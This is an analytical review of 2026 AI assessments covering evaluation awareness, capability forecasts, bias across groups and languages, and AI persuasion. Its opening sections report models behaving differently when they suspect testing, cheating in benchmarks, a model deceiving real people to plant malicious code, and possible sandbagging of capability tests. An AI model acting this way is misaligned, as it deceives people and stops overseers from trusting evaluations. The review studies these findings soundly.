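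A model may suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. To look for an effect on behaviour, Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse. Without this information, readers cannot correct the audit's results for the effect.

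In a small experiment, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less often when an opening line stated that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports that the line cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

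In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions.

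Both experiments' results fit the idea that a model's guess about what the testers want matters more than its knowledge of being in a test. The line that peralice added announced a test and also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the test's purpose. This is only a plausible explanation for the apparent conflict between the results, because the experiments involve different models and tasks.

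Models' awareness that they are being tested also makes it hard to tell whether training has worked. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code by deceiving real people outside the test. Newer models behaved better in follow-up experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Either could produce good test results, but only better training gives reason to expect good behaviour in real use.

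Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model believed that nothing was real. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can do as much harm as one that recognises they are real.

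Reassuring test results have lost more of their value to panels than alarming ones. The UN Panel warns that a model could lower its own score on a test of dangerous abilities, whether instructed to by people or by its own choice, and such deception is also one way people could lose control of a system. A low score would then show only that the model did not display the ability. A synthesis that pools older and newer results should therefore note which testers checked whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

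The UN Panel sees some promise in studying models' internal workings and in tracking their behaviour after release. Outside researchers can rarely examine the inside of a proprietary model, and a developer cannot track how an open-weight model behaves when people run it on their own computers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers also had far less time with new models before release, just as the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure.

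### Forecasts and scenarios for 2030

Extending a trend line can estimate what AI will be able to do in 2030, but it cannot show how likely the trend is to continue. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues therefore also used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. In a structured forecast, organisers ask many people to answer a precise question with a probability or a number. The respondents may be specialists or "superforecasters", who have a strong record of predicting events of all kinds. The organisers usually report the median answer.

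In one of the institute's studies, experts gave an even chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The UN Panel reports a figure of 88% in 2026. The two sources describe the set of problems differently, so the comparison is not exact, but AI seems to have passed the experts' 2030 forecast about four years early. This suggests that their range of uncertainty for 2030 was too narrow or centred on too low a score, though one missed forecast cannot show that the method is bad.

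A pilot study asked respondents how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Much of the disagreement about acceleration may therefore be about how soon AI can do such research.

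Forecasts of inputs are easier to check, but readers still need to know the starting year. Bengio and colleagues say in their key points that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but later in the chapter they say it could grow roughly 3,000-fold if the current trend continues. That trend is fivefold growth a year, which gives 125-fold growth after three years and 3,125-fold after five. So the two figures probably cover different periods, and a policymaker planning power stations could make a serious mistake by relying on either without its dates.

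The OECD took a different approach and described four possible worlds in 2030, which it considers all plausible:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What would lead there | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | Current methods hit limits, or investment drops | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
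| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can handle longer tasks and correct some of their errors | More computing power brings smaller gains | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators on digital tasks that take people a month | Larger training runs and new algorithms | Growth in the power of computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and revise their own strategies | Breakthroughs, with AI speeding up its own development | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

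The four scenarios have no probabilities attached, so it would be wrong to assume that the middle two are the most likely or that all four are equally likely. They are nearly impossible to refute as predictions because they cover almost everything from stagnation to systems more capable than people. They are more useful for testing policies. For example, a government can ask whether a training programme for programmers would still make sense in each scenario.

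The scenario where progress stalls has nevertheless become harder to believe for software. In that scenario AI can do hours-long tasks, but by November 2026 it could already do week-long ones. It still had four years to reach the month-long tasks in the scenario where progress continues. But the scenarios also cover memory, social interaction and physical work, and a time horizon for software is little help in judging those.

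### How fast a report ages

According to the 2026 Safety Report, which used evidence from before December 2025, most experts agreed that AI could not carry out multi-day projects independently. Within ten months of the report's publication, METR reported that AI could complete week-long tasks, at least in well-defined software work. The experts' view was reasonable at the time, but repeating it at the end of 2026 without its date would have been misleading.

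The UN report also became outdated quickly. Its top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam dates from about May 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools. The UN Panel does not specify whether the model it cites could use tools, so part of the rise may reflect a change in test conditions. Even so, a government relying on the July report in November would have had a poor idea of how well the best models could do on this test.

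The formula for time horizons gives a rough idea of how much AI capabilities can change during such delays. Over the two months between the Safety Report's cut-off and its publication, a 30-minute horizon grows to 37 minutes if it doubles every seven months, or 42 if it doubles every four. If the next edition appears in February 2027, the current evidence will be 14 months old by then, and 12 of those months will have come after publication. The horizon would have reached two hours on the slower trend and more than five and a half on the faster one.

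Publishing more often, as the Safety Report does with its Key Updates, helps with this part of the problem. The UN Panel published its first thematic brief about two months after the Hugging Face breach, far sooner than its next annual report. But a short update covers only one or two subjects. If a model becomes much better at programming, the assessments of cyberattacks, jobs and loss of control may need revision too. Governments would have to work out for themselves which findings in the last full report no longer held.

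A panel also cannot publish results that testers do not yet have. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a typical time-horizon evaluation and does not have the capacity to test every important model. At one point in 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Even a monthly update would have lacked those results. But panels can immediately start giving the model, date, success rate and permitted tools with each figure, so that readers can tell whether a newer result really differs from the one in the report.

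## Bias and unequal performance across groups and languages

Bias is a systematic difference in how an AI system treats or serves groups of people. In the 2025 Safety Report, Bengio defines it more narrowly, as systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews and often lead to unfair outcomes. The wider definition also covers a system that works badly in a person's language. Poor performance and unfair treatment need different remedies. Better data can improve translations, but treating groups equally sometimes means choosing between competing ideas of fairness.

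### How bias enters a system

Most training text is in English and reflects Western cultures. Developers take much of it from websites and digitised books, so cultures with a mainly oral tradition hardly appear. Bengio gives the example of a model meant to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi, which will not work as intended if its data come from mothers in urban Canada. More data does not always remove bias, because accurate records can preserve old injustices. For example, a model trained on a company's past hiring decisions learns which kinds of applicants the company used to reject.

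Labels are another source of bias. Annotators who do not know a culture may misread its jokes and sarcasm, or mark the speech of poorer people as unprofessional. The choice of what to label can also introduce bias, as when researchers use test scores and grades because they cannot observe academic potential directly. A model trained on those measures inherits their flaws.

The outcome of post-training depends on whose preferences developers reward. In the 2024 interim report, Bengio cites evidence that this training made models more politically biased and more likely to repeat a user's beliefs at the expense of facts. Safety work can also add bias, because removing toxic or private material from a dataset may change how much of the remaining text comes from each group.

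Developers can miss the problem with their tests. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, is centred on the United States and contains erroneous questions, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will do well in Kenya or Peru. An English-only model may also misinterpret users in a multilingual setting, even if it worked well in the developer's tests.

### What became firmer between 2024 and 2026

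Bengio's interim version relied heavily on work on specialised AI, where researchers had studied bias for much longer, including in facial recognition, software that predicts reoffending, and healthcare tools that underestimated the needs of patients from marginalised groups. Some of the clearest evidence of serious harm still comes from such systems. The UN Panel cites an American Civil Liberties Union count of at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on facial recognition. Nearly all of those arrested were Black.

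By January 2025 there was more evidence of bias in general-purpose AI. Bengio reports that image generators tended to depict pilots as men and hairdressers as women, and mostly showed adults aged 18 to 40 when the user gave no age. There was still little research on bias related to disability and age. At a leading conference on fairness in 2023, studies were twice as likely to address race and gender as they were to address age.

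In 2024, Bengio wrote that AI systems "exhibit a tendency" towards intersectional bias, which affects people who belong to more than one marginalised group. But a year later, Bengio called the evidence "nascent and inconclusive" because studies disagreed about who fared worst. In some studies of CV screening and news writing, models favoured White female names over Black female names, while in others Black or Hispanic men had the worst results.

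The most important addition in 2025 was bias based on dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked them to judge the writers, without revealing the writers' race. In a hypothetical trial where the text was the only evidence, the models convicted 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the speakers of Standard American English. In a murder case, they chose the death penalty for 28% of the first group and 23% of the second.

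No court decides cases this way, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts. The experiment is more useful as evidence about training. When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models directly about African Americans, the answers were much more positive than the judgements based on dialect, and human feedback widened this gap. A developer who asked only the direct question would therefore have concluded that the training had worked.

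Hiring studies show how much results depend on the model and the set-up. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put different names on more than 500 CVs and matched them to job descriptions using three models that score how similar two texts are, rather than chatbots. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85% of the tests and female names in only 11%.

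A year later, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found bias in the opposite direction in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked chatbots such as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview candidates who differed only in apparent race and gender. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups alike. With realistic details added, such as a company description and a rule to accept only the top 10% of applicants, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Developers may have overcorrected for the older bias, but this is only one possible explanation because the two studies used different models and tasks. The practical lesson for employers is to test the system with the prompts and documents they will actually use.

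*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each presented in 32 versions that differed only in how the patient was described. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. A hospital could not detect these biases by checking answers one at a time, because each answer might look reasonable.

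None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. They show that bias persisted in capable models up to 2025 and that its direction could change, so it is unwise to assume that newer models are fair or that they are biased in the same way as earlier ones.

The UN report of July 2026 does little to fill this gap. The UN Panel says there is growing evidence that poorly designed or tested systems can contribute to discrimination. The three works it cites for this are a 2020 paper on hiring software and two works on ways of detecting discrimination. The Panel charts several years of rising benchmark scores but has no comparable series for bias, so a government cannot tell from its report whether leading models are becoming fairer. Its evidence on language is stronger.

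### Unequal performance across languages

People speak more than 7,000 languages, and developers train and optimise AI models for only a small fraction of them. Even models built on dozens of languages perform well in only a few. The UN Panel cites recent studies that found the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages was not narrowing. This is firmer than the earlier Safety Reports by Bengio et al., which mainly pointed to the dominance of English in training data.

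Part of the gap comes from how models process text. They split it into "tokens", which are usually smaller than words, and developers choose the splits based largely on languages with a lot of data. The same sentence can therefore take many more tokens in an underrepresented language than in English. This makes it slower and more expensive to process, so speakers of that language may pay more and still get worse answers.

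The UN Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages, only about one in seven worldwide, have the social, economic, digital and data foundations for inclusion in AI systems but remain unserved. Investment in datasets and tests for these languages could bring results fairly soon, but many of the others may first need basic digital resources.

Unequal performance across languages can be dangerous in medical translation. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. In *Viability of machine translation for healthcare in low-resourced languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) documented translations that turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "You have been given intravenous insecticides". These examples do not show how often such errors occur, but a patient who cannot read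 the original has no way to spot them in a fluent translation.

The UN Panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless someone has adapted, constrained and tested them for the language and culture concerned. But it also reports that health workers in Rwanda responded positively to an AI application that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and that studies in Kenya found better patient outcomes with similar clinical support in English. The case for the English-language tool is stronger, because better patient outcomes are stronger evidence than a positive response from staff.

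The Panel also cites a health assistant that sorted patients by likely diagnosis with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a foreign product. The Panel uses this example to argue for designing systems around local conditions. But the Panel's source is a trade magazine's report on an assistant from the Russian company SberHealth, and the comparison does not separate the effect of local design from other differences between the products.

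Safeguards are unequal too. The UN Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable training data than in English. One of its sources is *All Languages Matter* by Wang, Tu and colleagues (2024), who tested four models on 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages. All four gave more unsafe answers in the other languages than in English. All ten languages were widely spoken, including Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, so the study is better evidence of a gap between English and other widely spoken languages than of one between English and languages with few speakers. The gap may well be wider for languages with few speakers, since developers have even less text for training and testing.

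A safeguard that works in the local language can still miss local forms of crime. In the Panel's example, a filter designed around American bank fraud might not detect a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms.

The language of a question can also change the political slant of the answer. Bengio describes a study in which one system gave more conservative answers in languages associated with conservative societies and more liberal answers in languages associated with progressive ones. A user who speaks only one of these languages would not notice the difference.

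A government that controls the media may be able to influence a model's answers without access to the model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 countries and found that models rated those with tighter media control more favourably. A likely mechanism is that state media publish large amounts of favourable text online, censorship removes some of the criticism, and developers then collect what is left as training data. The comparison fits this explanation but cannot prove it alone, because the countries also differ in language, wealth and the amount of text they produce. The UN Panel rightly says only that media control "might" shape outputs through training data.

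### Why developers cannot simply remove bias

Before training, developers can try to reduce bias by adding examples from underrepresented groups or masking attributes such as race. During training, they can reward fairer answers. After training, they can change the model's instructions or filter its outputs. Bengio finds that these techniques have brought substantial improvements but that none is reliable. Most companies combine several.

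Masking, the most intuitive technique, can fail because a model can infer race from a dialect, a name or a postcode. Testing one group at a time can also miss bias, since a system might treat women fairly on average and Asian people fairly on average but still disadvantage Asian women.

A deeper difficulty is that reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose a bank uses a classifier that predicts whether applicants will fail to repay a loan, and refuses everyone it flags. The base rate, p, is the share of a group who would in fact fail to repay. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people whom the classifier flags correctly. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of true cases it misses. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags, and it follows from the other three:

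FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 applicants, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both:

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail to repay | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Reliable borrowers | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

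The bank can correctly say that it treats the groups equally in one sense, because a flag is right 80% of the time in each. But reliable borrowers in group A can object that the bank is four times as likely to refuse them as reliable borrowers in group B, which is also true.

Equalising the false positive rates would create another inequality. To lower group A's rate to 0.05 while keeping the same PPV, the bank would have to miss 80% of that group's true cases instead of 20%. If it instead let group B's rate rise to 0.20 while keeping the same FNR, group B's PPV would fall to 0.5, so half of the bank's refusals in that group would be mistakes. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or in special cases, such as a classifier that never flags anyone wrongly.

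The best-known case is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) found that it rated 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending for both groups. But each group's recorded rate of reoffending was itself in doubt, because it depends partly on whom the police arrest, and a formula that takes the recorded rates as given cannot correct for that.

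Both early Safety Reports also give the counterargument that systems can often come close to meeting several definitions of fairness at once, and that reducing bias need not reduce accuracy much. The formula supports part of this. If the PPV rises to 0.95 and the FNR stays at 0.2, the false positive rates fall to about 0.04 and 0.01. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to about three, although a reliable borrower in group A is still four times as likely to be wrongly refused. Better classifiers therefore harm fewer people even when they cannot make error rates equal across groups.

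The calculation also applies to a general-purpose model whenever its answer amounts to a yes or no that someone can later check, as when it sorts patients into urgent and non-urgent cases. It does not apply directly to a story, a reference letter or a picture, which has no base rate and no false positives. For these outputs, the difficulty is agreeing on what would be fair. Google's Gemini produced images of women of colour as American senators in the 1800s and of ethnically diverse German soldiers in the Second World War. Bengio suggests that Google may have been trying to ensure diversity without foreseeing these requests. Varying the people shown is reasonable when the request is for "a doctor", but it makes historical images like these inaccurate.

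The theorem also does not excuse poor performance in neglected languages, because a translation of a doctor's instructions can be correct in both Tigrinya and English. The obstacles there are a lack of data, money and testing. A government that hears that perfect fairness is mathematically impossible should ask whether the speaker means the limit the theorem proves or poor performance in neglected languages.

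### Whether dropping bias neglects present harms

Bengio and colleagues left bias out of the 2026 Safety Report, citing the greater uncertainty at the frontier and the UN Panel's wider remit. They noted that the Bletchley summit's declaration also recognised fairness, accountability and privacy. The omission could still suggest to governments that discrimination matters less than risks that may never materialise, though Bengio and colleagues did not argue this.

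This is a sensible reason for dividing the work, since researchers have studied bias for longer than loss of control. It is a less convincing argument that bias is not a frontier problem. Dialect bias was a new finding in 2025, and Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias in some of that year's leading models. Unequal safeguards also affect the misuse risks that the report kept. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in another language, anyone with a translation tool can get the answer.

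The division of work also depends on the other panel doing its share. The 2025 edition had an eight-page chapter on bias. Eighteen months later, the UN Panel's report had two sentences on the right to non-discrimination, some scattered findings and a longer discussion of language. The panel's list of possible thematic briefs includes the environment, child safety and the legal system, but not bias as such. Tucker and colleagues' complaint that the UN report neglects everyday harms is therefore stronger on discrimination than on language. Until one of the panels returns to the subject, the most detailed assessment of bias that governments can get from either is the 2025 chapter, which its writers finished in December 2024.

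## Disinformation and manipulation of opinion

Unlike bias, manipulation has had a chapter in every edition of the Safety Report, and the UN Panel discusses it at length. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive. Public debate often conflates the claims that AI makes false content cheaper to produce, that it persuades people better, and that it changes political outcomes. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a thousand fake videos may persuade nobody, and a chatbot can change people's minds with accurate facts.

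The panels are much surer of the first two claims than of the third:

| Report | False content is cheaper | AI persuades | AI changes political outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Safety Report 2024 | Extremely cheap, often indistinguishable from human work | Somewhat sways readers | Little scientific evidence |
| Safety Report 2025 | Can cut the cost of producing content by up to 70% | As persuasive as people in experiments | No scientific consensus |
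| Safety Report 2026 | Fakes are harder to recognise than a year earlier | At least matches non-experts in experiments | Little systematic evidence of widespread or effective use |
| UN report 2026 | Easier to produce and target at scale | Depends heavily on how developers configure a model | Some elections "heavily influenced", though experts dispute specific cases |

In the 2025 edition, Bengio described a chain that starts with the intention to manipulate, continues with producing and distributing content, and ends with an effect on society. The evidence was strong for the early steps and sparse for the later ones. He attributed the sparse evidence to gaps in research and did not take it as proof that campaigns fail.

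### Cheaper and more convincing fakes

People are poor at recognising AI-generated content. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which participants mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

Most people who use deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) to do harm are not trying to win elections, and the harm to victims of pornography and fraud is far better documented than any harm to democracy. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that 99% target girls and women. Fraudsters have also used cloned voices and faces to trick executives into transferring millions.

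Since 2024, the Safety Report has cited experts who think the hard part of a disinformation campaign is getting content in front of people. If so, lower production costs matter less in politics. Some research also suggests that "cheapfakes", crude edits made without general-purpose AI, may do as much harm as sophisticated ones. An experiment in the 2025 edition is consistent with this view. People judged AI-written fake news to be about 20% less accurate than fake news written by humans, but shared both at a similar rate of about 12%.

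### The experiments behind the UN report's figures

Most of the UN Panel's figures on persuasion come from a single project. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

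The study compared a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible with several specific strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, raising the persuasive effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, a 27% increase. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

To test post-training, a "reward model" was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For a small open-weight model, this raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9, an increase of roughly half, which is the best case reflected in the Panel's "up to 51%". For commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63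 points.

| Figure in the UN report | Kind of number | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 51% from post-training | Relative increase | A gain of about 3 points for a small open-weight model |
| 27% from prompting | Relative increase | A gain of 2.26 points |
| 15–40% of claims | Share of all claims | Claims rated as likely misinformation |
| Up to 25 points | Percentage points | Average movement on an agreement scale among people who had disagreed |

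The Panel's two increases come from separate comparisons with different baselines, although its statement that prompting adds "another 27%" suggests that they can be combined. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, 69% above the average of 9.4 across everything they tested.

The 25-point figure probably comes from David Rand, one of the researchers. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most optimised model shifted "opposition voters" by that much. The closest figure in the 2025 preprint is an estimated 26.5 points among participants who initially disagreed with the statement. They were "opposition voters" only in that they opposed a policy. A participant who moved 25 points, from 20 to 45 on the scale, would still disagree with the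 statement.

The study by Lin and colleagues, which the Panel also cites, is closer to a real vote. Two months before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, for roughly six minutes according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Even the American effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to real politics.

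The Panel's range for the share of false claims is reasonable, but its low end is typical of ordinary models and its high end of models pushed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 16% of claims as inaccurate in the average condition and 30% in the most persuasive ones. When told to use facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 38% of its claims wrong, and GPT-4.5 got 44% wrong in one experiment.

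When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that falsehood itself does not persuade. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Rand explains that a model that needs a great many facts will eventually run out of good ones. Training the open-weight models on examples of successful conversations made their claims about five percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy that the UN Panel mentions may therefore result partly from how developers train a model.

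### AI against expert persuaders

The 2026 Safety Report concluded only that AI was often at least as persuasive as non-experts in conversation and could match experts in writing static text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results from newer experiments, which compared AI with four groups of people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The researchers offered cash prizes and let the debaters choose the issues and research them in advance.

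| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still lost by about four points. The AI's lead over them disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This is good evidence that AI's advantage in these conversations comes from volume, although the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed and length because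 the restriction changed both.

The results also bear on whether AI can instil false beliefs as easily as true ones, which the 2026 Safety Report left open. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants largely could not tell when their partner was making things up. This supports the UN Panel's statement that false claims persuade as well as true ones, a stronger position than the Safety Report took a few months earlier. The evidence is still correlational, because true and false claims were not randomly assigned.

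Talking to AI also led people to donate more money in a separate experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, it raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of this influence faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, a median of ten months after the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the charity participants could donate again about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. In the 2025 project, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The experiments used different models, but together they suggest that a single conversation matters most when it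 takes place shortly before a vote.

### From experiments to elections

In an experiment, the researcher pays people to read what the AI writes. A campaign has to find an audience, hold its attention and compete with the other side. A rough calculation shows how much this matters:

average shift across the electorate = share of voters reached × effect that remains on voting day

If a campaign got 5% of voters to have a long conversation with its chatbot the day before the election, an effect of 12.9 points would move average opinion by about 0.65 points. If the conversations took place ten months earlier, 1.9 points of the effect would remain by the election, and average opinion would move by about 0.1 points. These are points on an attitude scale, so the effect on votes could be smaller or larger. A shift of this size could matter in a very close contest but not in most others. The evaluation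 gap between tests and real use is therefore especially wide for persuasion.

Field evidence mostly measures how often people use AI, and rarely measures its effect. The UN Panel cites a count by the security company Recorded Future, which found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, or about two per country. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or had them planned for 2024. Researchers will have missed some deepfakes, especially in private messages, but the count hardly suggests that they were common. It also does not measure how many people saw or believed them.

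The intent behind individual cases is clearer than their effect. Before a primary election in New Hampshire, robocalls using a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. The US Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant responsible $6 million, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all charges. In another country's parliamentary election, fake audio of an opposition figure circulated shortly before voting. The Panel does not estimate how many votes either fake changed.

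Romania is the most serious case and the hardest to interpret. Its Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election, which the UN Panel calls the first time a country has annulled a presidential election because of digital interference. Test accounts on TikTok reportedly saw content for one candidate several times more often than content for a rival, though TikTok disputed this. The annulment is still legally disputed, and the platform's recommendations are only one of several contested causes.

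Even if the test accounts' results were representative, they would be evidence about how a recommendation algorithm selects what users see, not evidence that chatbots or deepfakes persuaded Romanian voters. The case therefore supports concern about how content is distributed more than concern about AI-generated content. A court can also annul an election because the process was unfair, without establishing what the result would otherwise have been.

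There is little research on actual effects. The 2025 Safety Report cites a review of 99 studies of fake news, only eight of which tried to measure direct impact. Those eight generally found that consumption was limited and concentrated in particular groups, which casts doubt on whether fake news widely sways elections. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that AI companies had investigated influence operations on their own systems and found little evidence that people widely shared the content. Only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. That share could be too low, since people and software both miss AI-written text, and companies have an interest in finding little harm. Still, the field evidence shows no effects close to those in the experiments, which makes the UN Panel's sentence about "heavily influenced" elections hard to defend.

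### The liar's dividend and synthetic consensus

AI could also damage politics without persuading anyone of a particular falsehood, because the existence of deepfakes makes real evidence easier to deny. The benefit this gives dishonest people is called the "liar's dividend". For example, if a journalist publishes a genuine recording of a minister asking for a bribe, the minister can now call it a deepfake instead of having to explain it, as he would have twenty years ago. He only has to create enough doubt to keep his supporters.

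The UN Panel defines the term but gives no real case, so its report cannot show how often the tactic works. The 2024 and 2025 Safety Reports raised the same worry, but the 2025 edition suggested that people may adapt to AI as they did to photo-editing software, by changing how they judge whether a picture is credible. Deepfakes may also make recordings less reliable as evidence in court.

Well-meant warnings could increase the liar's dividend, which is the benefit people get from falsely claiming that a real recording is fake. The more often people hear that any video may be fake, the more plausible such a claim becomes. Public information campaigns therefore have to teach people how to confirm that a recording is real as well as how to suspect a fake.

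"Synthetic consensus" is AI-generated content that simulates broad public agreement where none exists. For example, a company that wants to build a dam could have AI agents write 20,000 letters to a government consultation, each in a different style and with a different personal story. Every letter might be factually accurate, but the company would still be deceiving the government about how many people had written.

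Synthetic consensus, or fabricated agreement, is hard to catch by checking facts. Older campaigns were often detectable because they posted identical text, but a language model can vary each message at almost no cost. The UN Panel warns that groups of AI agents could coordinate, infiltrate online communities and fabricate agreement. One of its main sources for this warning is a 2026 article in *Science* on how "malicious AI swarms" can threaten democracy. The Panel reports no measurement of how common such swarms are.

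### Why the two panels sound different

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues described the use of AI to influence people as "documented but not yet widespread". Five months later, the UN Panel warned of a gradual erosion of the shared reality that public trust and democratic debate require. New evidence explains little of this difference, because both panels rely on the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The results of that team's contest with expert persuaders came too late for the Safety Report, and the UN Panel's discussion does not include them.

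Differences in scope explain more of the contrast between the two assessments. The Safety Report's chapter is mainly about people who use general-purpose AI to manipulate others. The report defines manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. The UN Panel considers the whole information system, including recommendation algorithms that amplify divisive posts, the finances of journalism, and state control of the media. These other pressures could do serious damage even if deliberate AI campaigns are rare.

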